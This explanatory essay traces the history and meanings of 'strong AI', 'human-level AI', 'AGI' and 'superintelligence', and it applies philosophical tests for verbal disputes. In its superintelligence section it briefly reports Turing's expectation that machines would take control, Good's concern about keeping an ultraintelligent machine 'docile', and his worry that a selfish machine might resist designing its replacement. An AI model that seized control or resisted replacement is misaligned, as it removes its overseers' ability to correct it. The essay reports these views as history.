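# "Strong AI", "human-level AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence": what the terms mean to researchers and transhumanists, and how they affect communication

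## What are these terms, and who uses them?

"Strong AI", "human-level AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are names for very capable artificial intelligence. Computer scientists, company executives, philosophers and futurists use them, sometimes as near-synonyms and sometimes to mean different things. Arguments about whether AGI has arrived, or when it will, often depend on what the speaker means by the term.

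### The terms in plain words

Human-level AI is AI that performs as well as humans, though the phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and what conditions. AGI is AI that can handle a wide range of problems, including new ones. Its opposite is "narrow" AI, built for a defined task such as playing chess. Superintelligence is an intellect that exceeds humans in nearly all fields. In the usual definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it exceeds them greatly. In philosophy, strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, but in futurist writing it means AI at or above human level.

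"Strong AI" has several meanings. A glossary entry on AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, first gives the philosopher John Searle's meaning, the thesis that programs can have "a mind in exactly the same sense human beings have minds". It adds that people outside that debate use the term more or less interchangeably with "AGI" or "human-level AI", which the same entry defines separately. "Strong AI" on its own could therefore mean any of these three things, and a few writers also use it for superintelligence. A machine could fit one meaning but not another; for example, it might do every job in an office without having a mind in Searle's sense.

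"Human-level AI" also has more than one meaning. AISafety.info defines it as AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* from AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, defines it as AI that matches human capabilities in virtually every domain of interest, but warns that people use the term ambiguously. A system that equalled people on two thirds of such problems and failed badly on the rest would meet the first definition but not the second. AISafety.info also points out that AI's strengths and weaknesses are very different from a person's, so a machine that is at least human-level at everything will probably be far above human level at some important tasks. If so, there may never be a machine that is roughly equal to people at everything.

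The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines AGI as a type of AI system that addresses a broad range of tasks "with a satisfactory level ...". The entry includes a note that people often use the term in a much stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can.

### The groups

The largest group is AI researchers as a whole, who work on vision, language, robotics, planning and much else. Most of them can do their jobs without any of the four terms. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field in March 2025, AGI was one of 17 topics (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). This reserve has a history. According to the report (AAAI, 2025), the field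 went through several "winters" because it had promised too much, and before the rise of deep learning even many machine learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role.

The AGI research community is much smaller. It consists of the researchers around the AGI workshops, conferences, journal and society, active since the 2000s, who openly aim to build general intelligence. Its best-known organiser is Ben Goertzel, who with Shane Legg brought the term into circulation in the early 2000s. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes his rough definition among the many it collects. That definition requires general scope and good generalization across goals and contexts, without mentioning humans.

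Transhumanists hold that technology can and should take humans beyond their present biological limits. Very capable AI interests them as part of that change, so for them the terms are also about what will become of people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of his day. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the passage as an example of AGI framed in "quasi-divine terms".

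Writers on AI risk, who include philosophers, forecasters, and computer scientists, ask what could go wrong if machines come to surpass people. They want a term for the point at which the danger becomes serious, and "AGI" may not mark that point. AISafety.info notes that an AI that could program well enough to improve itself repeatedly could have sudden and dangerous effects before it qualified as AGI.

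For companies, AGI is a stated goal and a reason to raise money. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more in a round led by SoftBank in April 2025. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* lists AGI among the aims of both deals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each circulate their own working definition, fitted to the company's plans and its account of the risks.

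These groups overlap a good deal. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later wrote *Superintelligence*, a central book for writers on AI risk. Goertzel has chaired Humanity+, the transhumanist organisation that grew out of that association. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter of the AAAI report, is both a leading AI researcher and a prominent writer on AI risk. According to that chapter, many leading academics have dropped the old reserve and signed statements such as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The groups are still distinct, since a person can fear superintelligence and have no interest in transhumanism, and a roboticist may have no view on either.

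### Four ways a word can mislead

People from these groups can misunderstand each other because of several problems with the terms. These problems need different solutions, but people usually describe them all by calling the terms "vague".

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word "child" to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean either anyone's offspring, of any age, or an offspring who is still immature, and a speaker can resolve the ambiguity by saying which they meant. The second sense is also vague, because nobody can name the day on which childhood ends. A speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. They can propose eighteen as a cut-off, which others will judge by how simple and fruitful it is and how much existing usage it preserves.

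"AGI" is both ambiguous and vague. It has two ISO/IEC senses, one covering a broad range of tasks and the other all human tasks. Even in the first sense, it is vague how many tasks make a range broad. Aguilera Briones finds that the seemingly more exact formula "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Specifying them removes much of the ambiguity, but borderline cases can remain, as they do when "tall" becomes "tall for a basketball player".

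Whether a term is ambiguous or vague affects what a reasonable person should do next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that a word has a second sense gives nobody a reason to change a belief about the thing itself, but learning that a case is borderline does. Someone who learns that a ferry is borderline seaworthy, for example, should stop asserting that it is seaworthy. By the same reasoning, two people who use "AGI" in different senses can both keep their opinions, while two people who disagree about a borderline system should both become less sure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, because one vague expression is related to many more precise ones, but even under that classification the two problems call for different responses.

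In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) used the term for concepts such as "art" and "democracy", over which people argue endlessly, with respectable reasons on every side. He required such a concept to be "appraisive", meaning that it credits something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and must be open to unpredictable change. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word and have some grasp of their criteria.

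Gallie's illustration is a bowling championship with no scores or judges, where the title belongs to whoever plays best. One team works on speed, another on direction or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win the others over to the team and to their idea of good bowling. Gallie considered the objection that the teams might be playing different games and that the shared word hides this. He answered that they are in the same contest if their styles all derive from an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play everyone accepts as the way the game should be played. He added in a footnote that a contested concept is also liable to be ambiguous at first and is persistently vague, so the categories overlap.

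Aguilera Briones claims only that "AGI" partly fits Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. To call a machine generally intelligent is to credit it with something people prize, but they rank its parts (learning, memory, reasoning, breadth of skill) differently. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, traces the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values about intelligence and technology. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar. The human mind is the natural candidate, but Goertzel's definition doesn't depend on it. Gallie also wrote about words of praise, whereas "AGI" is a word of alarm as well. A writer on AI risk who hears a company announce AGI may think of an emergency, even though the company is claiming a success. The partial fit still supports Aguilera Briones's prediction that better evidence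 about what machines can do will not by itself end the argument.

People who define AGI the same way can still disagree about whether present methods, given more computing power and data, will lead to it. In the AAAI's survey of 475 people, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, according to zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. The survey dates from early 2025, before the current systems, and its respondents were concentrated in academia (67%) and North America (53%), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The 76% figure is also harder to interpret because respondents with different ideas of AGI may have given the same answer for different reasons.

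### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell these cases apart in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of a term in it. In William James's classic example, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people dispute whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from its front to its side and its back. Everyone agrees about the movements, so nothing is left to dispute once the two meanings are distinguished.

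People often cannot say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that does not require them to. He calls it the method of elimination, and it has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed term, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, where that disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, it is part of it if agreeing on the new sentence, either way, would bring reasonable parties to agree on the old one.
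3. If such a sentence turns up, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If none does, it was verbal.

If we ban the word "murderer", people who dispute whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer still disagree about whether he used a knife on his former wife. But people who dispute whether Pluto is a planet may well have nothing left to disagree about once we ban "planet".

Suppose A says that AGI is here and B says that it is decades away. If both had to restate their claims without using "AGI", "human-level AI" or "strong AI", A might say that a single program writes working code, translates, drafts letters and answers examination questions at least as well as an average adult. B might say that no machine will be able to take over every job people do, including nursing and plumbing, for another twenty-five years. If each accepts the other's restated claim, they never disagreed about machines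 and were only using "AGI" for two different thresholds.

Suppose instead that A accepts B's description of the threshold but expects machines to reach it within five years. This disagreement is real, and defining the terms will not settle it. But it is not strictly part of the original dispute, because even if B convinced A about jobs, A would still cite the code and the examinations as evidence that AGI is here. Chalmers allows that the test may turn up a substantive dispute "in the vicinity", and that the parties do better to discuss that one.

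Or suppose that B meant much the same by "AGI" as A did, but doubts that the program can handle problems unlike those in its training material. Then banning the term reveals that they were disagreeing about a fact from the start. An experiment could settle the question, and A and B would then also agree about whether the program is AGI.

The dispute is hardest to settle when A and B agree on every fact and forecast but each wants "AGI" to name their own threshold. For disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests numbering the senses. A's threshold becomes AGI-1 and B's becomes AGI-2, and the question is whether A and B still disagree about either. They may, since A may think that AGI-1 already calls for new laws, while B thinks that only AGI-2 would. Gallie would have expected some disagreement to remain. He observed that showing people the variety of uses of "democracy" does not stop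 them arguing about its proper use, since each party holds that its own use is the right one. Chalmers also allows for this. He notes that it matters a great deal what a community counts as "torture", for example, so a dispute over such a word can be verbal without being *merely* verbal.

The test can miss real disagreements. If a language had only one moral word, for example, speakers barred from using it couldn't state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially basic concepts. "AGI" probably isn't such a case, but strong AI in Searle's sense might be, because people barred from using "mind" and then "conscious" could still disagree but have no words left to say how. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal is a serious charge with a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers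 tend to choose their words with care. That reason applies less to public argument about AGI.

People can also agree on a statement without meaning the same thing by it. Two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may be forecasting different events, and since neither objects to the other's statement, nothing prompts them to check. When a contract or statute uses the word, the parties cannot set it aside. Someone has to decide what it means before anyone can know whether the conditions have been met, as Chalmers says of law and promises.

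## Why did some researchers start to say "AGI"?

Some researchers adopted "AGI" in the early 2000s because they wanted to build broadly capable machines and disliked the existing names for them. "AI" had come to mean mostly programs for single tasks. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", sounded insulting to other researchers. A physicist had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but he was warning about an arms race, not naming a research programme.

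### "Strong AI" and the Chinese room

In Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), strong and weak AI are two opinions about what we can learn about the mind from computer programs. According to weak AI, computers are a powerful tool that psychologists can use to state their hypotheses more exactly and to test them. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands things, and the program also explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but criticized work such as Roger Schank's at Yale, where programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader infers that he didn't eat it, though this is never stated, and Schank's programs could make the same kind of inference.

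To show that running a program is not enough for understanding, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, so he concluded that the computer wouldn't understand anything either. Some researchers replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that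 he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He accused his critics of simply assuming that the system understands. But he also took it for granted that nothing made up of the man and his rules could understand what the man doesn't.

Searle used "strong" to describe how much a theorist claims, not how much a machine can do. His argument assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly, so no test score could establish strong AI in his sense. He held that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but that it could not get those powers just by running a program.

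Searle's own wording made it easy to miss that "strong AI" was a thesis about programs. His abstract also uses the term for any attempt to create intentionality artificially. (Intentionality is the mind's capacity to be about something, as a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.) A reader could take "strong AI" to be the name of what such a project would produce.

Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly what Goertzel now means by "AGI", and contrasted it with "narrow AI" instead of "weak AI". A machine doesn't have to understand anything to be strong AI in this sense, so a program that only matched symbols could qualify if it performed well enough.

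### "Human-level AI" and the original goal

Computer scientists who regretted that their field had lost its early ambition often used the term "human-level AI". One was John McCarthy, a founder of the field. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a paper from the late 1990s, he traced the idea to a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing. McCarthy complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing discoveries had led many people to redefine AI. Under some of the new definitions, people would still do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself.

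McCarthy was most concerned with how to decide what is relevant. In what he called a "bounded informatic situation", somebody decides in advance which phenomena to take into account. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from Newton's theory of gravity has usually decided to ignore the gas that escapes from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. McCarthy thought that almost all experimental work in AI, and perhaps all of it, had stayed within such bounds, and that systems restricted this way could not reach human level.

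People usually have to think without such bounds, in what McCarthy called the "common sense informatic situation". His example was an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student might propose dropping the barometer from the roof and timing its fall, or offering it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Nobody could list in advance everything a marker might need to know to judge such answers, but a human-level program would still have to cope with them.

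McCarthy gave no exact threshold for human level. Elsewhere in the paper, he argued that defining inherently approximate concepts precisely is a waste of time. His example was that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Mount Everest, even though it is unclear exactly which rocks belong to it. He was explaining how a program should handle common sense, but the point also applies to "human-level AI". Everyone could agree that a chess program was not human-level AI without agreeing where the boundary lay. An approximate concept is less useful for classifying a machine near the boundary, but no such machine existed in the 1990s.

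Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, made a similar complaint in *Eye on the Prize* (1995). He recalled that the main goal of AI had at first been to invent programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, but that the emphasis had moved to "performance programs", which are highly competent only in a limited area. He didn't want to discard these, and expected generally competent programs to use them as tools, much as people do. He also believed that the field was starting to return to its old goal. In 2005 he still urged researchers to build general systems that could learn many jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human work that machines could do.

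So the complaint that AI had become too narrow was already familiar from respected figures before anyone organised a research community around "AGI". Their phrase, "human-level AI", was also available. Goertzel doesn't mention it in his account of how he chose a new name, but in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) found "human-level" confusing for the same reason AISafety.info gives: a machine as good as people at everything would probably be far better at some things. He proposed calling such a machine "human-capable AGI".

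### Gubrud's warning about an arms race

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper is mainly about "assemblers", hypothetical molecular machines that could build products from tiny components and also copy themselves. Gubrud feared that assemblers would upset the military balance between great powers.

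The argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security* depends on how fast such machines could multiply. If they could copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, each copying cycle that a country missed would leave its rival with about twice as many weapons, and a country that started an hour late would be behind by sixteen to one, at least until its rival began to run out of materials or energy. Neither side could safely wait if it suspected that the other had begun. Gubrud also argued that the resulting standoff would be unstable, because opposing forces packed together in the oceans and in space could destroy each other so quickly that striking first would be an advantage.

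Gubrud thought that advanced AI could lead to much the same danger even if nobody built an assembler. People limit industrial production and military operations because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being forced into senseless wars. If machines could replace them throughout the economy and the army, a government could wage war without needing human cooperation. A fully automated production system could also reproduce itself, though probably much more slowly than assemblers.

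His definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" fits this concern. He meant AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They must also be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They need not resemble a brain or be "conscious", since only their ability to replace human brains in these tasks mattered to his argument. A machine can therefore be AGI in Gubrud's sense whether or not it really understands anything, which was Searle's question.

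Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" as if it needed little introduction, and he also used "advanced artificial intelligence" to mean much the same thing. His proposals were about arms control and an international security system. Goertzel and his colleagues didn't know about his paper when they chose the same term a few years later.

### A new title for "Real AI"

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", on ways to build powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), an early version of one of its chapters, gives the book's full title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". "Artificial General Intelligence" later became the title.

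Goertzel thought that the title "Real AI" was too controversial. He doesn't explain why, but it would have implied that other researchers' AI was not real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't especially love it but soon decided that it was better than the alternatives. In his 2023 account, he adds that Pei Wang and Peter Voss, who also wrote chapters, took part in the discussion. Springer published the book as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a copyright date of 2007, though Goertzel has since given the year as 2005.

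Goertzel saw two drawbacks in "strong AI". The first was that its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems, and was also inaccurate, since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a rather strong player. Kurzweil had avoided this problem by using "narrow AI" as the opposite, but the editors thought that "strong" and "narrow" made a poor pair. The second drawback was that Searle had already given the term a different meaning. Goertzel describes it as the hypothesis that we should assume a system has a mind if it behaves as if it has one. Searle's own definition is slightly different, because it concerns what a program is enough to produce, not what we should infer from behaviour.

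"AGI" had the advantage of containing the familiar "AI". It also recalled the "g factor" in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a common factor, g, which IQ tests try to measure. The link gave the term a scientific background, though a disputed one. Goertzel acknowledged in 2023 that psychologists disagree about what IQ tests measure, and that animal psychology offers no clear way to decide whether cats or dogs are smarter. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. She argues that abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

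The g factor is also a pattern found in people, and machines need not show it. A person who is very good at chess will probably do reasonably well on many other mental tests, but Deep Blue could only play chess. This is a good reason to distinguish general from narrow machines, but it means that a machine's scores on a few human tests may be weak evidence of how general it is.

Goertzel admitted that all three words of the name were imperfect. "Artificial" suggests an artifice or tool, and he hoped to build more than tools. "General" is too strong, because every real system has limits and is better at some kinds of problem than others. "Intelligence" has no totally clear meaning outside highly abstract mathematics, and Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than 70 definitions of it. Goertzel still liked the name well enough, and he noted that it was catching on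 with both scientists and the futurist media.

The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* doesn't claim to define AGI exactly, but argues that the term has a clear qualitative meaning. It describes AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Such a system can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. The preface contrasts work on these systems with narrow AI and with purely theoretical research on the nature of intelligence.

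Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one doesn't mention humans. It also requires some self-understanding, which Gubrud would have considered irrelevant unless the job called for it. A machine that could run mines, fly aircraft and plan battles as well as people, but had no understanding of itself, could meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's. A robot with the abilities of a bright ten-year-old might meet the book's definition, since it could learn to solve many new problems, but it wouldn't meet Gubrud's because it couldn't run a mine or command an army. "AGI" was ambiguous almost from the beginning, before any company had a reason to stretch its meaning.

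Goertzel doesn't regard the lack of a precise definition of AGI as a practical problem. Biologists have no agreed definition of life either, and they still study viruses and create new organisms. The comparison works well for research, since a biologist can learn how a virus reproduces without deciding whether it is alive. It is less helpful when someone announces that they have built AGI, because whether they are right may depend on the exact definition.

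### A name for a minority

The new name also identified the kind of research the book's contributors were doing. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel classed the vast bulk of the AI field as "narrow AI". They acknowledged that some narrow AI programs were extremely successful, but said that the projects in the book were "quite different" because they aimed explicitly at general intelligence. A researcher working on medical diagnosis could accept the label "narrow" without admitting that the work was weak or wasn't real AI.

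The name "AGI" was more polite than "Real AI", but the editors still thought that most of the field had neglected the more important problem. Goertzel and Pennachin quote Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, who said in an interview that the field had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Their description of the book on AbeBooks, a bookselling site, contrasts AGI work with "run-of-the-mill" AI research.

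Two computer scientists who spoke to Scientific American disagree about the new term. Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Some researchers were frustrated that their colleagues, encouraged by successes such as Deep Blue, were concentrating on single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative". She thinks it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting time on frivolous aims. She points out that some of the narrow work, including teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

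Mitchell and Bryson could both be right, because Mitchell is describing what the researchers wanted and Bryson how the term affected everyone else. But Bryson's claim that the division was arbitrary conflicts with what Goertzel in 2014 called the "core AGI hypothesis", the idea that building systems with broad scope and strong generalization is qualitatively different from building narrower ones. According to Goertzel, most of the AGI research community have worked on some version of this hypothesis. If it is true, the field needed a separate name for this work, but if narrow systems can gradually become general as researchers extend them, the division is closer to arbitrary. Goertzel reports that AI researchers are far from agreeing on this.

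Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have since made it harder to distinguish narrow AI from AGI. Goertzel still classed the models of mid-2023 as narrow, but he conceded that they don't always look narrow, because they cover a broad range of tasks compared with any one person. He suggested replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope", meaning that a system has a fixed range and cannot generalize to contexts very different from those within it. By that standard, a system that can do many tasks is still not AGI if it cannot go beyond its range, and this is harder to judge than whether a program can do anything besides play chess.

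The first people to use the name came from more than one of the groups that use it today. The contributors listed for Goertzel's *Artificial General Intelligence* include the computer scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. Yudkowsky, who wrote the chapter on levels of organization, later became a prominent writer on AI risk. Voss's chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence*, also appeared on Kurzweil's website, where futurists could read it. From 2006, Goertzel also used the name for a series of meetings, which gradually spread it among AI researchers.

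The term could still be awkward to say in public. An article carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes a talk that Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, gave in San Francisco in August 2010. He began by saying that he would discuss different approaches to building "AGI", but stalled before he said the term.

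## What do transhumanists mean by "superintelligence"?

Transhumanists use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything. Many of them also associate it with much longer lives, moving human minds into computers, or human extinction, and some hope to become superintelligent themselves. These associations affect how people understand the word, even though they aren't part of its definition.

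In the Transhumanist FAQ, a guide from the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as something that can "radically outperform the best human brains" at almost everything, including social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Bostrom (1998) had sent an early draft, *FAQ*, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. In it, he left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It could be a computer program, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry. As with Gubrud's AGI, a machine could qualify whether or not it really understands anything.

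### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had described such an intellect decades earlier, under the name "ultraintelligent machine". His argument about what it would do is still the usual reason for expecting superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
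2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

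The third step is plausible. A machine that is a far better designer than the people who designed it should be able to improve on their work. But Good compared the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of engineers contribute to a modern computer, and a machine that outdid each of them might not outdo all of them working together.

The fourth step needs a further assumption about how hard each improvement is, because Good's premises are compatible both with intelligence that grows without limit and with intelligence that levels off. Suppose we could score the intelligence of machines, and the first one scores 100. If every machine is 10% better than the one that designed it, the fiftieth successor scores about 11,700. But if the first improvement adds 10 points, the next adds 5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, no machine ever reaches 120.

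Chalmers made an assumption of this kind in *The Singularity* (2010). His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the matter as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligent a machine becomes each time it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem.

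Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* gave an earlier version of the argument, based on speed. Yudkowsky noted that computers were doubling in speed about every two years, while the human engineers doing the work thought no faster. But if the engineers were AIs running on the new computers, each doubling would make them think twice as fast. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the computers would be infinitely fast. That is physically impossible, so the series has to break down somewhere. The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, which is also the problem with the fourth step.

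Good had given more detail in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a little more again. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the best hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses. He guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the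 twentieth century.

### Hopes and fears

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized "the Singularity" as a name for what would come next. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses it for the point at which intelligence greater than ours starts to drive progress and our existing models of the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, or people might become superhuman, either through close connections with computers or through biology.

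*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, but the two ideas are slightly different. Good described a process in which machines improve machines, while Vinge was mostly concerned with what people living before the singularity can predict about what follows it. The Transhumanist FAQ defines the singularity as a hypothetical time when technology changes the world almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. It gives self-improving intelligence as the most likely cause, not as part of the definition. Someone could therefore accept Good's argument but doubt that there will be a singularity in this sense, because they think the explosion would take decades.

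Both writers thought the change would affect nearly everything. Good expected machines to eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation, and to design robots so efficient that they would cause unemployment. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, so that rival machines couldn't come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect to each other.

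In his 1998 draft, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists "tend to want to grow into and become superintelligences themselves". The 2003 FAQ says this only of "many" transhumanists, and describes two routes. One is to improve the brain gradually with drugs, implants and other tools. The other is uploading, or transferring a mind from a brain to a computer, for example by scanning the brain's connections and running the same computations electronically. An upload wouldn't age, could keep backup copies in case of accidents, and would be easier to enhance than a biological brain. People who want to live for thousands of years therefore have a reason to care about superintelligence apart from what machines can do at work.

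These ideas were closely connected in Yudkowsky's early writing. In 1999 he ranked ideas about the future by "shock level", according to how strange a person would have to be to discuss them calmly. He put human-equivalent AI at level three, with uploading, and ultraintelligence at level four, with the Singularity and the end of life as we know it. Soon afterwards he started the SL4 mailing list, named after the fourth level. Its members encountered "superintelligence" as part of a whole picture of the future, whereas a computer scientist might take it to mean only a very high score.

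Good began his 1965 paper with a hopeful sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a much more frightening abstract, Vinge predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

But both writers had hopes as well as fears. Good (1959) had already said in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible, but in the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe allows. Even this worried him, because he thought a mind that never grew would eventually start repeating itself,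 and one that kept growing might end up with little sympathy for the person it had once been.

Even in Vinge's best case, the human era ends, because people turn into something else. A transhumanist could agree that superintelligence will "end the human era" and look forward to it, while most other readers would take Vinge's sentence as a threat.

Writers on AI risk later put more weight on the danger. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom argues in his best-seller *Superintelligence* (2014) that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Turing had already voiced this fear in 1951. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes him as saying that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

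These consequences don't follow from the definition of superintelligence alone. Curing ageing, for example, might require experiments that take decades however clever the experimenter is. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay similarly objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection also applies to ordinary science. So a person can expect superintelligence without expecting uploading or immortality, and someone who finds immortality absurd hasn't shown that superintelligence is impossible.

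Vinge seems to have conflated whether machines can understand with how well they can perform. He listed Searle's argument against machine minds among the reasons the Singularity might never happen. But Searle's argument is about understanding, and Good's intelligence explosion could still happen if machines could design better machines without understanding anything.

### Faster or smarter?

An intellect could be better than ours because it does the same kind of thinking much faster, or because it can think in ways that we can't. Vinge called the first "weak superhumanity" and the second "strong superhumanity". The Transhumanist FAQ calls them weak and strong superintelligence. This use of "strong" is unrelated to strong AI, in either Searle's sense or Kurzweil's.

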